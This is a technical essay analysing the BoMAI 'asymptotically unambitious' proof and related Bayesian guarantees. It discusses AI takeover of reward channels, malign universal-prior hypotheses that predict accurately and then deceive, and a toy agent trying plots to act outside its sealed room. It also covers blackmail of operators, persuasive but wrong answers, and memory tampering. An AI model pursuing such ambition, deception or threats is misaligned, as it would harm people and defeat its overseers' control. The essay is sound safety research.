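# Limit guarantees and early behaviour: what "asymptotically unambitious" proofs allow before the benign hypothesis wins

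## Bayesian agents, the universal prior and three strengths of guarantee

A Bayesian agent is a program that holds many hypotheses about its surroundings, gives each a weight, updates the weights as observations arrive, and chooses actions based on what the hypotheses predict. AI theorists often study an extreme case, in which the agent weighs every hypothesis that a computer program can express. No physical machine could run such an agent, but mathematicians can prove theorems about it. The standard example is AIXI, a reinforcement learner designed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. After each action, AIXI receives an observation and a numerical reward, and it acts to collect as much reward as it can. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, justify studying AIXI partly on the grounds that large neural networks, like it, lean towards simple explanations.

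A reward maximizer that understood its situation well enough could collect more reward by taking over the reward channel, and disabling the people who might take it back, than by doing its job. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) presented what they believed to be the first algorithm that loses this incentive in the limit. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), works in a sealed room and maximizes only the reward of the current episode. They call a model of the world benign if, in that model, an episode's reward does not depend on how that episode's actions affect the outside world. An agent that plans with a benign model is unambitious because, in that model, gaining power outside the room would not increase its reward.

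"Asymptotically" is a large qualification. BoMAI has to learn its model of the world, and the theorem guarantees only that it uses a benign model from some episode onward, without specifying which episode.

### Weighing hypotheses

Write $\mu$ for the true environment, the hypothesis that gives the real probabilities of what the agent will observe. Write $\nu$ for any hypothesis on the agent's list and $w(\nu)$ for its prior weight, the share of belief the agent gives it before any data. The average of all the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by belief, is the Bayes mixture $\xi$:

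$$P_\xi(h)=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,P_\nu(h),$$

where $h$ is the history so far. After seeing $h$, the agent replaces each prior weight by

$$w(\nu\mid h)=w(\nu)\,\frac{P_\nu(h)}{P_\xi(h)}.$$

A hypothesis gains weight if it gave the actual history more probability than the average did, and loses weight if it gave less. The agent's way of choosing actions cancels out because it contributes the same factor to the numerator and the denominator.

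Take a coin and an agent with only three hypotheses about it. The coin is in fact fair. The weights move like this over three tosses that come up heads, heads, tails:

| | Fair | Heads 3/4 of the time | Always heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any toss | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After heads | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| After heads, heads | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| After heads, heads, tails | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |

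A false hypothesis leads after two tosses, and the third toss rules it out. A Bayesian agent that updates correctly and has a true hypothesis on its list can still be guided for some time by a false one.

How much a hypothesis influences the agent's actions depends on how the agent plans. One design plans with only the MAP (maximum a posteriori) model, the single hypothesis with the highest current weight. After two heads, this agent is certain that the next toss will be heads. The other design plans with the whole mixture, which puts the chance of heads at about 79%. If offered a bet that wins on heads but is ruinous on tails, the MAP planner would accept and the mixture planner might well refuse. Cohen and colleagues' agent, BoMAI, picks its MAP model at the start of each episode and plans with that, while Ebtekar and Cohen's agent plans with the mixture. A mixture planner hedges, but it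 also lets every bad hypothesis influence its plans in proportion to its weight.

Both constructions need $\mu$ to be on the list with a prior weight $w_\mu$ above zero, because no amount of evidence can raise a weight of zero. The list therefore has to be enormous, since the real world is complicated and the only obvious way to be sure of including it is to include everything computable.

### The universal prior

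An infinite list cannot carry equal weights, so the designer needs a rule for shrinking them. The universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964, gives shorter programs more weight. The usual formula comes from imagining a universal computer (one that can run any program) that reads a program written by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Any particular program of $\ell$ bits then turns up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. If no valid program is the beginning of another, these probabilities add up to at most one, so they can serve as weights.

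Each extra bit therefore halves a hypothesis's starting weight. A rival whose program is 10 bits shorter than the true environment's starts with 1,024 times the true environment's weight. If the true environment takes 1,000 bits to write down, $w_\mu$ is about $10^{-301}$. This is tiny, but many of the theorems require only that $w_\mu$ be positive.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the formal version. Its class consists of the lower semicomputable semimeasures, roughly all the probability assignments that a program can approximate from below. The $i$-th member has weight $2^{-K(i)}$, where $K(i)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of $i$, is the length of the shortest program that prints $i$.

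The weights are only roughly two to the minus program length because length depends on the programming language. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites invariance theorems showing that changing the universal computer changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. However, if translating between two languages takes 200 bits, a hypothesis's weight can differ between them by a factor of $2^{200}$. Enough data will eventually outweigh such a factor, but it would show in early behaviour.

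The alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in 2016 that weighting programs by length can give weight to malign hypotheses, which predict well for a time but lead people who act on their predictions to serve ends they would reject. A very short program can compute an entire simple universe, and intelligent life may evolve in some such universes. If its members work out that another civilization uses the universal prior for important decisions, they might make part of their universe print accurate predictions of what that civilization will see. Their program would gain weight by being right, and they could then issue a false prediction when it would serve them for that civilization to act on it. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would specify a universe containing such reasoners, while any important use of the prior would involve something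 like a million bytes of observations. Xu also argues that a program that predicts well and then deceives need not be longer than one that only predicts well, because the reasoners choose when to deceive and nobody has to write the switch into the program. A critic in the Alignment Forum thread *response to what does the universal prior actually look like* argued that simulated reasoners could never learn which part of their world the program prints as output. In Christiano's retelling of the argument there, they write to many candidate places at once. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a former sceptic grants that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but still guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

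### On-policy and off-policy prediction

Data can test only a hypothesis's predictions about actions the agent takes (on-policy predictions). A hypothesis may therefore make perfect on-policy predictions and still be very bad at predicting the results of actions the agent does not take (off-policy predictions).

Suppose a room contains a green button and a red one. A mentor, meaning a trusted human who can act in the agent's place, presses green a thousand times and gets a reward of 0.8 each time. Hypothesis A predicts 0.8 for green and 0.1 for red. Hypothesis B predicts 0.8 for green and 1 for red. Both gave the observed rewards the same probability, so the ratio between their weights has not changed. If B has the higher weight when the agent takes over from the mentor, a MAP planner presses red immediately, although it has no evidence about what red does. Pressing red makes the prediction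 about it on-policy, so the agent learns whether B was right, but this may be too late if the button does something irreversible.

The agent can also make the opposite mistake. If A leads and A is wrong, the agent leaves the red button alone and never learns that A is wrong. Ebtekar and Cohen cite a result of this kind by Leike and Hutter, who show that an agent that plans optimally by its mixture may fail to act optimally in the true environment, even in the limit, if it overestimates how much it would lose by exploring.

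Cohen and colleagues give a less artificial case. In one model of the world, the agent's reward is whatever the human operator types in, while in another it is the number stored in a certain memory cell of the computer. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, the two models make identical predictions, so the data cannot distinguish them. Their predictions differ for one untried plan, in which the agent tricks the operator into starting, after leaving the room, some process that alters the cell. Under the memory-cell model, that plan might bring maximal reward. Accurate on-policy prediction therefore does not by itself make an agent unambitious, and the BoMAI proof needs a further argument about the prior to favour the harmless model.

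### Ville's inequality

When two hypotheses do make different predictions, there is a limit to how far luck can carry the false one. Call the false hypothesis $\rho$ and consider its likelihood ratio against the truth, $P_\rho(h)/P_\mu(h)$. It starts at 1 and moves with every observation. Ville's inequality, which *A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds* (2025) traces to Jean Ville's work of 1939, bounds its whole future. Under the true environment, for any $c>1$,

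$$P_\mu\!\left(\frac{P_\rho(h)}{P_\mu(h)}\ \text{ever reaches}\ c\right)\le \frac1c .$$

Ville's inequality is useful because its bound covers all moments together. Markov's inequality, a more elementary result, gives the same bound for any one moment fixed in advance. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) presents Ville's inequality as the extension of Markov's to all moments.

*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) develops an interpretation in terms of gambling. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets on $\rho$'s predictions, at odds that are fair if $\mu$ is true. The gambler's wealth is the likelihood ratio. No strategy makes money on average in a fair game, including stopping as soon as the wealth reaches $c$. If the wealth reaches $c$ with probability $p$, the average final wealth is at least $pc$. This average cannot exceed the initial dollar, so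 $p\le 1/c$.

When the coin is fair and the rival hypothesis is "always heads", each head doubles the rival's likelihood ratio and the first tail sets it to zero permanently. The ratio reaches 8 only if the first three tosses are all heads. This has probability 1/8, which exactly equals the bound from Ville's inequality. In the table above, "always heads" started at 0.20 and "fair" at 0.50, so the rival needed a ratio of at least 2.5 to match "fair". Ville's inequality limits the chance of this to at most 40%. The actual chance is 25%, because the ratio jumps from 2 to 4, so the first two tosses must both be heads.

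A rival overtakes the truth only when its likelihood ratio exceeds $w_\mu/w_\rho$. If the truth starts with 100 times the rival's weight, the rival has at most a 1% chance of ever leading. But if the rival starts with more weight than the truth, it leads from the outset and the inequality gives no protection. This is normal under the universal prior, because a great many programs are shorter than the one for a complicated world and so start with more weight. Until observations eliminate those rivals, a MAP planner may be acting on one of them.

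The inequality does keep the true environment $\mu$ from being eliminated. It applies to the mixture $\xi$ as well as to individual rivals, so the probability that the likelihood ratio of $\xi$ to $\mu$ ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. By the update formula, the weight of the true environment therefore always stays above $\delta w_\mu$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For example, with probability at least 99%, the true environment always keeps more than a hundredth of its prior weight, however long the agent runs. Because this bound holds from the first step, a designer can use it to build an agent that consults every hypothesis above a low enough weight threshold, and so will probably always consult the true one.

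### Three strengths of guarantee

Let $B_i$ equal 1 if the agent shows a given type of bad behaviour in episode $i$ and 0 otherwise. A theorem can restrict the $B_i$ in several importantly different ways.

A limit guarantee is a proof that the good behaviour holds from some unspecified time onward:

$$P_\mu(\exists i_0\ \forall i>i_0:\ B_i=0)=1 .$$

The BoMAI theorem has this form, except that its probability only approaches one as the designer tightens a setting of the prior. The number $i_0$ can be 6 or a trillion, and it can differ between runs of the agent, so no single number works for all of them.

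A total-error bound limits the sum over all time:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_i B_i\Big]\le C,$$

with $C$ fixed in advance. Solomonoff's bound on prediction error is the classic example, though there the summed quantity is a continuous measure of inaccuracy instead of a count of bad episodes. For a count, a total-error bound implies the limit guarantee, because a sum of zeros and ones can stay finite only if the ones run out. It also adds a budget. It does not fix when the agent spends the budget.

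An every-step guarantee covers the agent's whole life from its first action. It either rules the bad event out or keeps its probability small:

$$P_\mu(\exists i:\ B_i=1)\le\delta .$$

Ville's inequality gives a guarantee of this kind, so designers who want safety from the start often use it. Ebtekar and Cohen also prove a safety property that holds not just in the limit, for an agent that hands control to a mentor when its expected reward drops too low.

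A toy agent that certainly misbehaves in episodes 1 to 5 and never again satisfies the limit guarantee with $i_0=5$. Its total is exactly 5, so it also satisfies any total-error bound with $C$ of 5 or more. With $C=10$, it could misbehave in five more episodes and still satisfy the bound. It fails the every-step guarantee for every $\delta$ below 1, because it is certain to misbehave at some point. If the five bad episodes were instead numbers 1,000,001 to 1,000,005, all three results would be the same, although anyone who had watched the first million episodes would have judged the agent safe.

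An every-step guarantee does not imply the other two, either. Suppose a single random draw at the start makes an agent misbehave in every episode with probability 0.001, and in none otherwise. The agent meets an every-step guarantee with $\delta=0.001$, but it fails the limit guarantee as written, and its expected number of bad episodes is infinite. A buyer who fears one irreversible disaster would still prefer it to the agent that is certain to misbehave five times.

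None of the three formulas contains a term for how much damage a bad episode does. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* raises the same difficulty for machine learning in general, that even a guarantee that errors are very rare can allow one at a very important moment. How much harm can an agent do while still satisfying a limit guarantee or a total-error bound? And if one early catastrophe is enough to make such a guarantee worthless, what would we have to give up to make the agent safe from the first step?

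## What the proof of "asymptotically unambitious" establishes

A human operator sits in the sealed room with the computer that runs BoMAI. BoMAI acts by printing text on a screen, and the operator types text back and enters a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step. BoMAI's rewards for an episode are therefore final before its actions in that episode can affect anything outside the room.

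BoMAI normally plans each episode with its MAP model. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, and this happens more often when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from it. Cohen and colleagues need the mentor for their proof that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, but their safety proof holds however the actions are chosen.

The room makes ambition pointless, but BoMAI also has to believe that it does. The example of the altered memory cell showed that data alone cannot ensure this belief, so the prior has to ensure it.

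Cohen and colleagues treat each model as a program with two working memories. One is unlimited, but the program can use it only between episodes. The other has a fixed number of cells, $\ell$, and is all the working memory the program has while it reads an episode's actions and outputs the rewards. The prior multiplies a model's weight by a number $\beta$, between 0 and 1, for each of these cells:

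$$w(\nu)\ \propto\ p_k\,\beta^{\ell},$$

where $p_k$ is the weight of the program itself. (The 2020 paper leaves the dependence on the program unspecified. A simple product is the natural reading.)

A model of the true situation can stop simulating the outside world during an episode and simulate what it missed afterwards, when memory use isn't penalised. A model in which outside events affect the current episode's reward must compute those events before it outputs the reward, so it should need more memory cells. Suppose it needs 40 more and $\beta$ is 0.01. If the two programs have equal weight before the memory penalty, the second model starts with $10^{-80}$ times the weight of the true one. This ratio stays the same as long as both models make the same predictions about the actions BoMAI takes.

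### Reading the theorem

The safety result, which Cohen and colleagues call Eventual Benignity, is

$$\lim_{\beta\to 0}\ P^{\pi^B}_{\mu}\big[\exists i_0\ \forall i>i_0:\ \hat\nu^{(i)}\ \text{is benign}\big]=1 .$$

Here $\pi^B$ is BoMAI's way of acting and $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ is its MAP model at the start of episode $i$.

The designer chooses $\beta$ before switching the agent on, and it stays fixed while the agent runs. The limit means that for any $\delta > 0$, the event in the brackets has probability at least $1-\delta$ if $\beta$ is small enough. For a particular $\beta$, the event may still have some chance of failing, and in any run where it fails, the agent returns to non-benign models infinitely often.

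The words "there exists $i_0$" are inside the brackets, so $i_0$ depends on the history, as it does in any limit guarantee. For a given world and $\beta$, the chance of having settled by episode $n$ rises towards the chance of ever settling as $n$ grows, so there is some $n$ by which nearly all the runs that ever settle have done so. But the theorem gives no way to calculate this $n$, and no single $n$ works for every world.

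"For all $i>i_0$" means that the good behaviour is permanent after episode $i_0$. The theorem places no condition on episodes up to $i_0$, so BoMAI may use a benign model in all of them or in none. An observer cannot tell whether the agent has passed $i_0$, because a finite record of good episodes does not rule out BoMAI using a non-benign model later.

A model is formally "benign" if, for every possible sequence of actions, the rewards it outputs match the probabilities of some real-world quantity that does not depend on the outside effects of the same episode's actions. That quantity need not be the reward the operator enters. For example, a model that outputs full reward whenever a certain nonsense word appears on the screen is wrong but benign, because the screen is in the room.

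*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), the longer journal version of the paper, points out that a non-benign model may match nothing recognizable in the world. Many of the models that BoMAI uses before $i_0$ could therefore be inaccurate without involving ambition. The theorem does not distinguish harmless errors from ambition, and it allows both.

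### How the proof works

The proof combines a fact about accuracy, a lemma about memory and an assumption that connects the two.

The fact about accuracy comes from *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009). Hutter proves that if a predictor always uses its MAP model, chosen from a countable list that includes the true one, then with probability one its probabilities converge to the true ones in total variation distance. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two models give to the same event, over all events in the entire future. For a finite list, the argument goes roughly as follows. The likelihood ratio of each model to the truth converges. If the limit is zero, the model eventually has less weight than the truth and stops being the MAP model. If the limit is positive, an older theorem by Blackwell and Dubins implies that the model's predictions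 merge with the true ones. An infinite list takes extra work because some models may merge much later than others.

For BoMAI, this means that from some episode onward the MAP model is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth about everything that will happen, given how BoMAI acts. Hutter also explains why nobody can say when. Suppose the list has two models. One predicts the digit 1 forever, and the other, which is true, predicts 1 for $n$ steps and 0 from then on. If the false model starts with more weight, the predictor follows it for $n$ steps, because there is no evidence against it until the first 0. Since $n$ can be any number, no bound follows from the true model's place on the list. Hutter has explicit bounds for predictions that look a fixed number of steps ahead, but BoMAI's proof needs accuracy about the whole future, where these bounds no longer apply.

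Lemma 1 deals with memory. Write $\text{Space}(\nu)$ for the number of cells that a model may use within an episode. The lemma is

$$\lim_{\beta\to 0}\ \inf_{\pi}\ P^{\pi}_{\mu}\big[\exists i_0\ \forall i>i_0:\ \text{Space}(\hat\nu^{(i)})\le \text{Space}(\mu)\big]=1 .$$

In words, if the penalty is severe enough, BoMAI probably stops using models that need more memory than the true one. The $\inf_\pi$ means that this holds even for the worst way of choosing actions. The proof needs this because changing $\beta$ can change the MAP model, and therefore BoMAI's actions and the data it receives.

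To prove the lemma, Cohen and colleagues combine all the models that need more memory than $\mu$ into a single hypothesis $\rho$, their weighted average. The posterior weight of $\rho$ is at least that of any model in it, so if one of those models is the MAP model, $\rho$ weighs at least as much as $\mu$. Hutter showed that the likelihood ratio of $\rho$ to $\mu$ returns to $c$ or above infinitely often with probability at most $1/c$. Every model in $\rho$ has at least one more cell than $\mu$, so as $\beta$ shrinks, the prior weight of $\rho$ falls faster than that of $\mu$. Once the prior weight of $\mu$ is more than $c$ times that of $\rho$, the probability that a model needing more memory than $\mu$ is the MAP model infinitely often is below $1/c$, and the designer can make $c$ as large as desired.

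Cohen and colleagues connect memory with ambition through the Space Requirements Assumption. They assume that, for small enough $\varepsilon$, every non-benign model that is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, given how the agent acts, uses more memory than $\mu$.

In late enough episodes, the MAP model is accurate and uses no more memory than $\mu$. By the assumption, any accurate non-benign model uses more memory than $\mu$, so the MAP model is benign from that point on. The episode $i_0$ in the theorem is the later of the episode when the MAP model becomes accurate and the episode when models that use more memory than $\mu$ stop being the MAP model.

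The intuition behind the assumption is that it takes more memory to model the room and the outside world together than the room alone. In 2021 Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence of this on a public leaderboard of programs that learn simulated control tasks. For each of ten tasks, they took the smallest neural network that scored above the median and compared the width of its largest layer with how many numbers describe the state of the task. That width was 8 for a pendulum task with 3 numbers and 1,600 for a walking robot with 24. They call this evidence preliminary.

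Network width is quite weak evidence for the assumption, which concerns the least memory any program would need, because programmers choose widths for many reasons. An easier version of the same walking task, also with 24 numbers, needed a width of only 400, so width seems to track difficulty as well as size. None of the comparisons keeps the room the same and adds an outside world, which Cohen and colleagues name as the next thing to test.

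The 2021 version also counts a program's internal computation states as memory. A program can store information in these states as well as in its cells, and doubling the number of states adds as much memory as one extra cell. The 2020 penalty counts only the cells. Read literally, the 2020 assumption is therefore false if any accurate non-benign model exists, because somebody could rewrite that model to keep everything in its states and use as few cells as the design allows. The 2021 definition adds the base-2 logarithm of the number of states to the number of cells, so a program can no longer avoid the penalty this way.

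### An agent that is ambitious N times

Like the earlier toy agent that misbehaved five times, an agent that plans with a non-benign model in episodes 1 to $N$ and with a benign one in every later episode satisfies the formula, with $i_0=N$. An example shows that the theorem's other assumptions allow such an agent for every $N$.

Suppose BoMAI has the true model $\mu$ and $N$ rivals, each with more starting weight than $\mu$ and no more memory. Rival $k$ predicts that the current episode's reward will be 1, instead of the usual 0.8, if BoMAI persuades the operator to start process $k$ once the operator has left the room, and the process succeeds outside. No other rival predicts this. To make room in memory for this prediction, each rival leaves out some detail of the room. The detail first matters in episode $N$, when every rival wrongly predicts the operator's first message.

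In episode 1 the rival with the most weight is the MAP model, and BoMAI carries out that rival's plot. The reward is 0.8, which eliminates the rival. The other rivals, like $\mu$, predicted 0.8 for this plot, so their lead over $\mu$ is unchanged. In episode 2 the next rival becomes the MAP model, and BoMAI tries a different plot. If the mentor controls an episode, the current rival stays the MAP model for the next one. By the end of episode $N$ the operator's message has ruled out any remaining rivals, and BoMAI plans with $\mu$ from then on.

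At this point BoMAI may have tried up to $N$ different plots to influence the outside world, and all of the theorem's conditions still hold. The Space Requirements Assumption applies only to models that are accurate about the whole future, and no rival is, because until episode $N$ each is certain to make a later mistake whatever BoMAI does. A smaller $\beta$ does not help either. It does not change the prior weight, relative to $\mu$, of a rival with as many cells as $\mu$, and it increases the relative weight of a rival with fewer cells. That increase is also why a small $\beta$ can raise the total number of errors.

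The example works equally well for $N=3$ and $N=10^{12}$. It does not show that a realistic BoMAI would behave this way, because it assumes the rivals are present. But an argument that the early period is safe needs a premise that the theorem does not contain.

### Excluding memory-heavy models from the first episode

Lemma 1 is weaker than it needs to be. It uses Hutter's inequality, which bounds the probability that a ratio reaches $c$ infinitely often, so it allows memory-heavy models to lead in any finite number of early episodes. Ville's inequality gives a stronger result because it bounds the probability that the ratio ever reaches $c$. The derivation below adds to Cohen and colleagues' proof and does not come from their papers.

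Start with the odds of the pool against the truth,

$$O_i=\frac{w(\rho\mid h_{<i})}{w(\mu\mid h_{<i})},$$

where $h_{<i}$ is the history before episode $i$. Odds of this kind form a martingale if the model in the denominator is true, which means that their expected next value equals their present value. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) proves this in the course of constructing a statistical test, and states Ville's inequality in the form that we need here: the chance that such a quantity ever reaches $u$ is at most its starting value divided by $u$. (If the pool gives some probability to histories that $\mu$ rules out, the expected value can fall, and the inequality still holds.)

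A memory-heavy model can be the MAP model only if the pool weighs at least as much as $\mu$, that is, only if $O_i\ge 1$. Setting $u=1$ gives, for every way of choosing actions,

$$P^{\pi}_{\mu}\big[\exists i:\ \text{Space}(\hat\nu^{(i)})>\text{Space}(\mu)\big]\ \le\ \frac{w(\rho)}{w(\mu)} .$$

If the designer gives $\mu$ a starting weight at least $c$ times the pool's, then with probability at least $1-1/c$ no memory-heavy model is the MAP model at any episode. This guarantee requires nothing beyond what Lemma 1 required. The true risk will often be lower than $1/c$, because Ville's inequality is exact only if the quantity never jumps past its threshold, as *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) notes. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses the same inequality to limit how far a true theory's weight can ever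 fall.

How small does $\beta$ have to be? With the 2020 prior, and with program weights $p_k$ that add up to 1, the pool contains every program at every memory size above $\ell_\mu$, the number of cells in $\mu$. Writing $p_\mu$ for the weight of the true program,

$$\frac{w(\rho)}{w(\mu)}=\frac{\sum_k p_k\sum_{\ell>\ell_\mu}\beta^{\ell}}{p_\mu\,\beta^{\ell_\mu}}=\frac{\beta}{(1-\beta)\,p_\mu}.$$

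The memory of the true model cancels out. For small $\beta$, the requirement that this ratio be at most $1/c$ comes down to

$$\beta\ \lesssim\ \frac{p_\mu}{c}.$$

Suppose the true program has weight $2^{-1000}$, about $9.3\times10^{-302}$, and we want $c=100$, so that memory-heavy models are excluded with probability at least 99%. Then $\beta$ must be about $10^{-303}$, so each additional memory cell divides a model's starting weight by about $10^{303}$.

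Raising the confidence parameter $c$ from a hundred to a million only lowers the required $\beta$ from about $10^{-303}$ to $10^{-307}$. The length of the true program matters far more, since another 100 bits would require $\beta$ to be about $10^{30}$ times smaller. The designer doesn't know this length and has to guess generously. With $\beta=10^{-300}$ in the same example, the bound on the probability is about 11, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

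This calculation does not apply to the 2021 prior, under which a rival with slightly more computation states than $\mu$ can exceed it by a small fraction of a cell and incur only a small fraction of the penalty. A small enough $\beta$ still exists, but the formula above does not give it.

The table shows what can guide BoMAI in its early episodes once memory-heavy models are ruled out. It applies when $\beta$ is small enough for the chosen $c$ and the Space Requirements Assumption holds.

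| Memory compared with $\mu$ | Accurate about the whole future? | Benign? | Can it be the MAP model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | Either | Either | Never, with probability at least $1-1/c$ |
| No more | Yes | Yes | At any episode |
| No more | Yes | No | Never, because the assumption rules out such models |
| No more | No | Yes | Until accuracy sets in |
| No more | No | No | Until accuracy sets in |

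The danger before $i_0$ therefore comes from the models in the last row, which use little memory, are still inaccurate and are not benign. The rivals in the toy example were of this kind. The memory penalty cannot exclude these models, because it is no larger for them than for $\mu$. Only data can eliminate them, and the time this takes is the part of $i_0$ that has no bound.

### What the theorem leaves out

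Cohen and colleagues write that they "can only offer informal claims" about what happens before BoMAI is almost certainly unambitious. Their main claim is that BoMAI should learn early on that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to be dangerous. They describe this argument as hand-waving, and present BoMAI as progress towards an algorithm that someone could prove unambitious for its whole lifetime.

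The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the algorithm. All results in computer science depend on this assumption, as the paper rightly notes, but it matters more here than it would for a sorting program, because a non-benign model might recommend tampering with the computer's memory. If BoMAI did this before $i_0$, the theorem would no longer apply to the altered machine.

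Even after $i_0$, a benign model does not make BoMAI honest. An agent with no incentive to change the outside world can still change it a great deal through what it tells people. If the operator asks for a solution to a problem, BoMAI's reward depends on whether the operator finds the answer convincing, so errors the operator can't detect don't lower the reward. An operator who leaves the room with a persuasive but mistaken medical treatment plan could hurt people.

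Cohen and colleagues do not regard deception as a dangerous failure, because people can discover it and adjust the setup. They suggest, for instance, that after finding a fault in one proposal, a team of operators could ask BoMAI in the next episode for the best argument that a new proposal will fail. This seems reasonable if mistakes do little harm and come to light quickly, but it is less reassuring if somebody acts irreversibly on a bad answer.

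"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" takes blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward, and since it does not care about the outside world, it would have no reason to withdraw the threat. The paper replies that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. That works if the operator knows which actions would carry out the threat, or does nothing at all. The paper adds that a threat of existential catastrophe is probably not the most credible one available to BoMAI.

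The 2021 paper proposes two variants of BoMAI meant to give correct answers rather than merely convincing ones. In one, two agents in the same sealed room argue opposite sides of a yes-or-no question, and both lose if the door opens before the debate ends. In the other, the agent is scored on how well the operator predicts real events after talking to it. Cohen and colleagues note that this second agent would still need the sealed room, because without the room it would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with a better forecaster.

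## How much misbehaviour a bound on total prediction error allows

The toy agent that tried $N$ different plots satisfied BoMAI's theorem for every $N$. A bound on total error would limit $N$. The classic example is Solomonoff's bound, which *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* dates to 1978. It applies to any predictor that uses the whole mixture $\xi$ and gives the true environment $\mu$ a positive prior weight. For an agent like BoMAI, which predicts with a single model, the limit is enormously higher.

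### Solomonoff's bound

Let $x_t$ be the observation at step $t$ and $x_{<t}$ everything before it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the mixture's prediction for the next observation is from the true probabilities:

$$D_t=\sum_x \mu(x\mid x_{<t})\,\ln\frac{\mu(x\mid x_{<t})}{\xi(x\mid x_{<t})}.$$

$D_t$ is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If only one observation is really possible and the mixture assigns it probability $q$, then $D_t=\ln(1/q)$, so a probability of 1/2 means 0.69 nats and 1/1,000 means 6.9.

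Solomonoff's bound, in its general form, is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_\mu[D_t]\ \le\ \ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}.$$

The proof is short. The probability of a whole history is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the logarithm of each step's ratio is a difference between two consecutive terms:

$$\ln\frac{\mu(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})}=\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:t})}{\xi(x_{1:t})}-\ln\frac{\mu(x_{<t})}{\xi(x_{<t})}.$$

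When we add these up from step 1 to step $n$, each intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Everything cancels except the last term (the first is $\ln 1=0$), which leaves

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_\mu[D_t]=\mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})}\right].$$

The mixture is a weighted sum that includes $w_\mu\,\mu$, so $\xi(x_{1:n})\ge w_\mu\,\mu(x_{1:n})$ for every history. The ratio inside the logarithm is therefore at most $1/w_\mu$. Since $1/w_\mu$ does not depend on $n$, the resulting bound also holds for the infinite sum.

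The agent with three hypotheses about a fair coin gave the true one a weight of 0.5, so its total prediction error over all time is at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. Before the first toss, its mixture gives heads a probability of 67.5% instead of 50%, which is an error of 0.065 nats.

We can use Pinsker's inequality to convert the bound on total error into a bound on the number of errors. By this inequality, the squared total variation distance between two predictions is at most half their divergence. Each step where the mixture's prediction of the next observation is off by at least 0.1 in total variation distance therefore adds at least 0.02 nats to the total, so the expected number of such steps is at most $50\ln(1/w_\mu)$. If $w_\mu$ is $2^{-1010}$, the bound is about 35,000 steps over an unlimited lifetime. This is a strong result for a predictor that starts out knowing nothing about its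 world.

### A rival that waits

Suppose the true hypothesis has a weight of $2^{-1010}$ and a malign rival has a weight of $2^{-1000}$. The budget is $1010\ln 2$, about 700 nats. The rival makes the same predictions as the true hypothesis until step $T$, when the observation is certain to be 0 but the rival predicts 1 with complete confidence. Suppose also that by then the data have eliminated every other hypothesis that matters.

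Before step $T$ the two hypotheses give every observation the same probability, so the rival's weight stays 1,024 times the other's. At step $T$ the mixture gives the true observation a probability of 1/1,025, which adds $\ln 1025$, or about 6.9 nats, to the total prediction error. The observation then rules out the rival. The whole episode uses about 1% of the error the bound allows.

This calculation does not depend on $T$. The deviation adds 6.9 nats to the total whether it happens at step 10 or step $10^{12}$, and the rival adds nothing before then. A long record of accurate prediction does not make the deviation less likely either, because the true hypothesis has the same record.

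The cost depends on how much of the mixture the rival holds when it deviates:

| Rival's share of the mixture | Cost of one confident false prediction, in nats | Number that fit into 700 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024/1,025 | 6.93 | 100 |
| 1/2 | 0.69 | 1,010 |
| 1/100 | 0.0101 | about 69,700 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.000001 | about 700 million |

The lower rows matter because when an agent plans with the mixture, even a hypothesis with a small share can change the plan if it predicts a large enough gain or loss.

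The right-hand column gives upper limits rather than predictions. To reach 100 deviations of the first kind, the list would need a series of rivals, each with about a thousand times the combined weight of all those below it. The highest-weighted rivals would be programs only a few dozen bits long that imitated a complicated world perfectly until their turn to deviate. Such programs seem unlikely to exist. But one deviation requires only one rival and uses about a hundredth of the error the bound allows.

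A rival can also exert influence by skewing many predictions slightly. Suppose an event has a true probability of 50% and the rival predicts 60%. The rival loses, on average, only 0.02 nats of its lead over the truth per prediction. A lead of 1,024 to 1 is 6.9 nats, so the rival can skew about 340 such predictions before it falls behind. People who acted on those forecasts would have used slightly wrong probabilities throughout, although no single observation would have looked suspicious.

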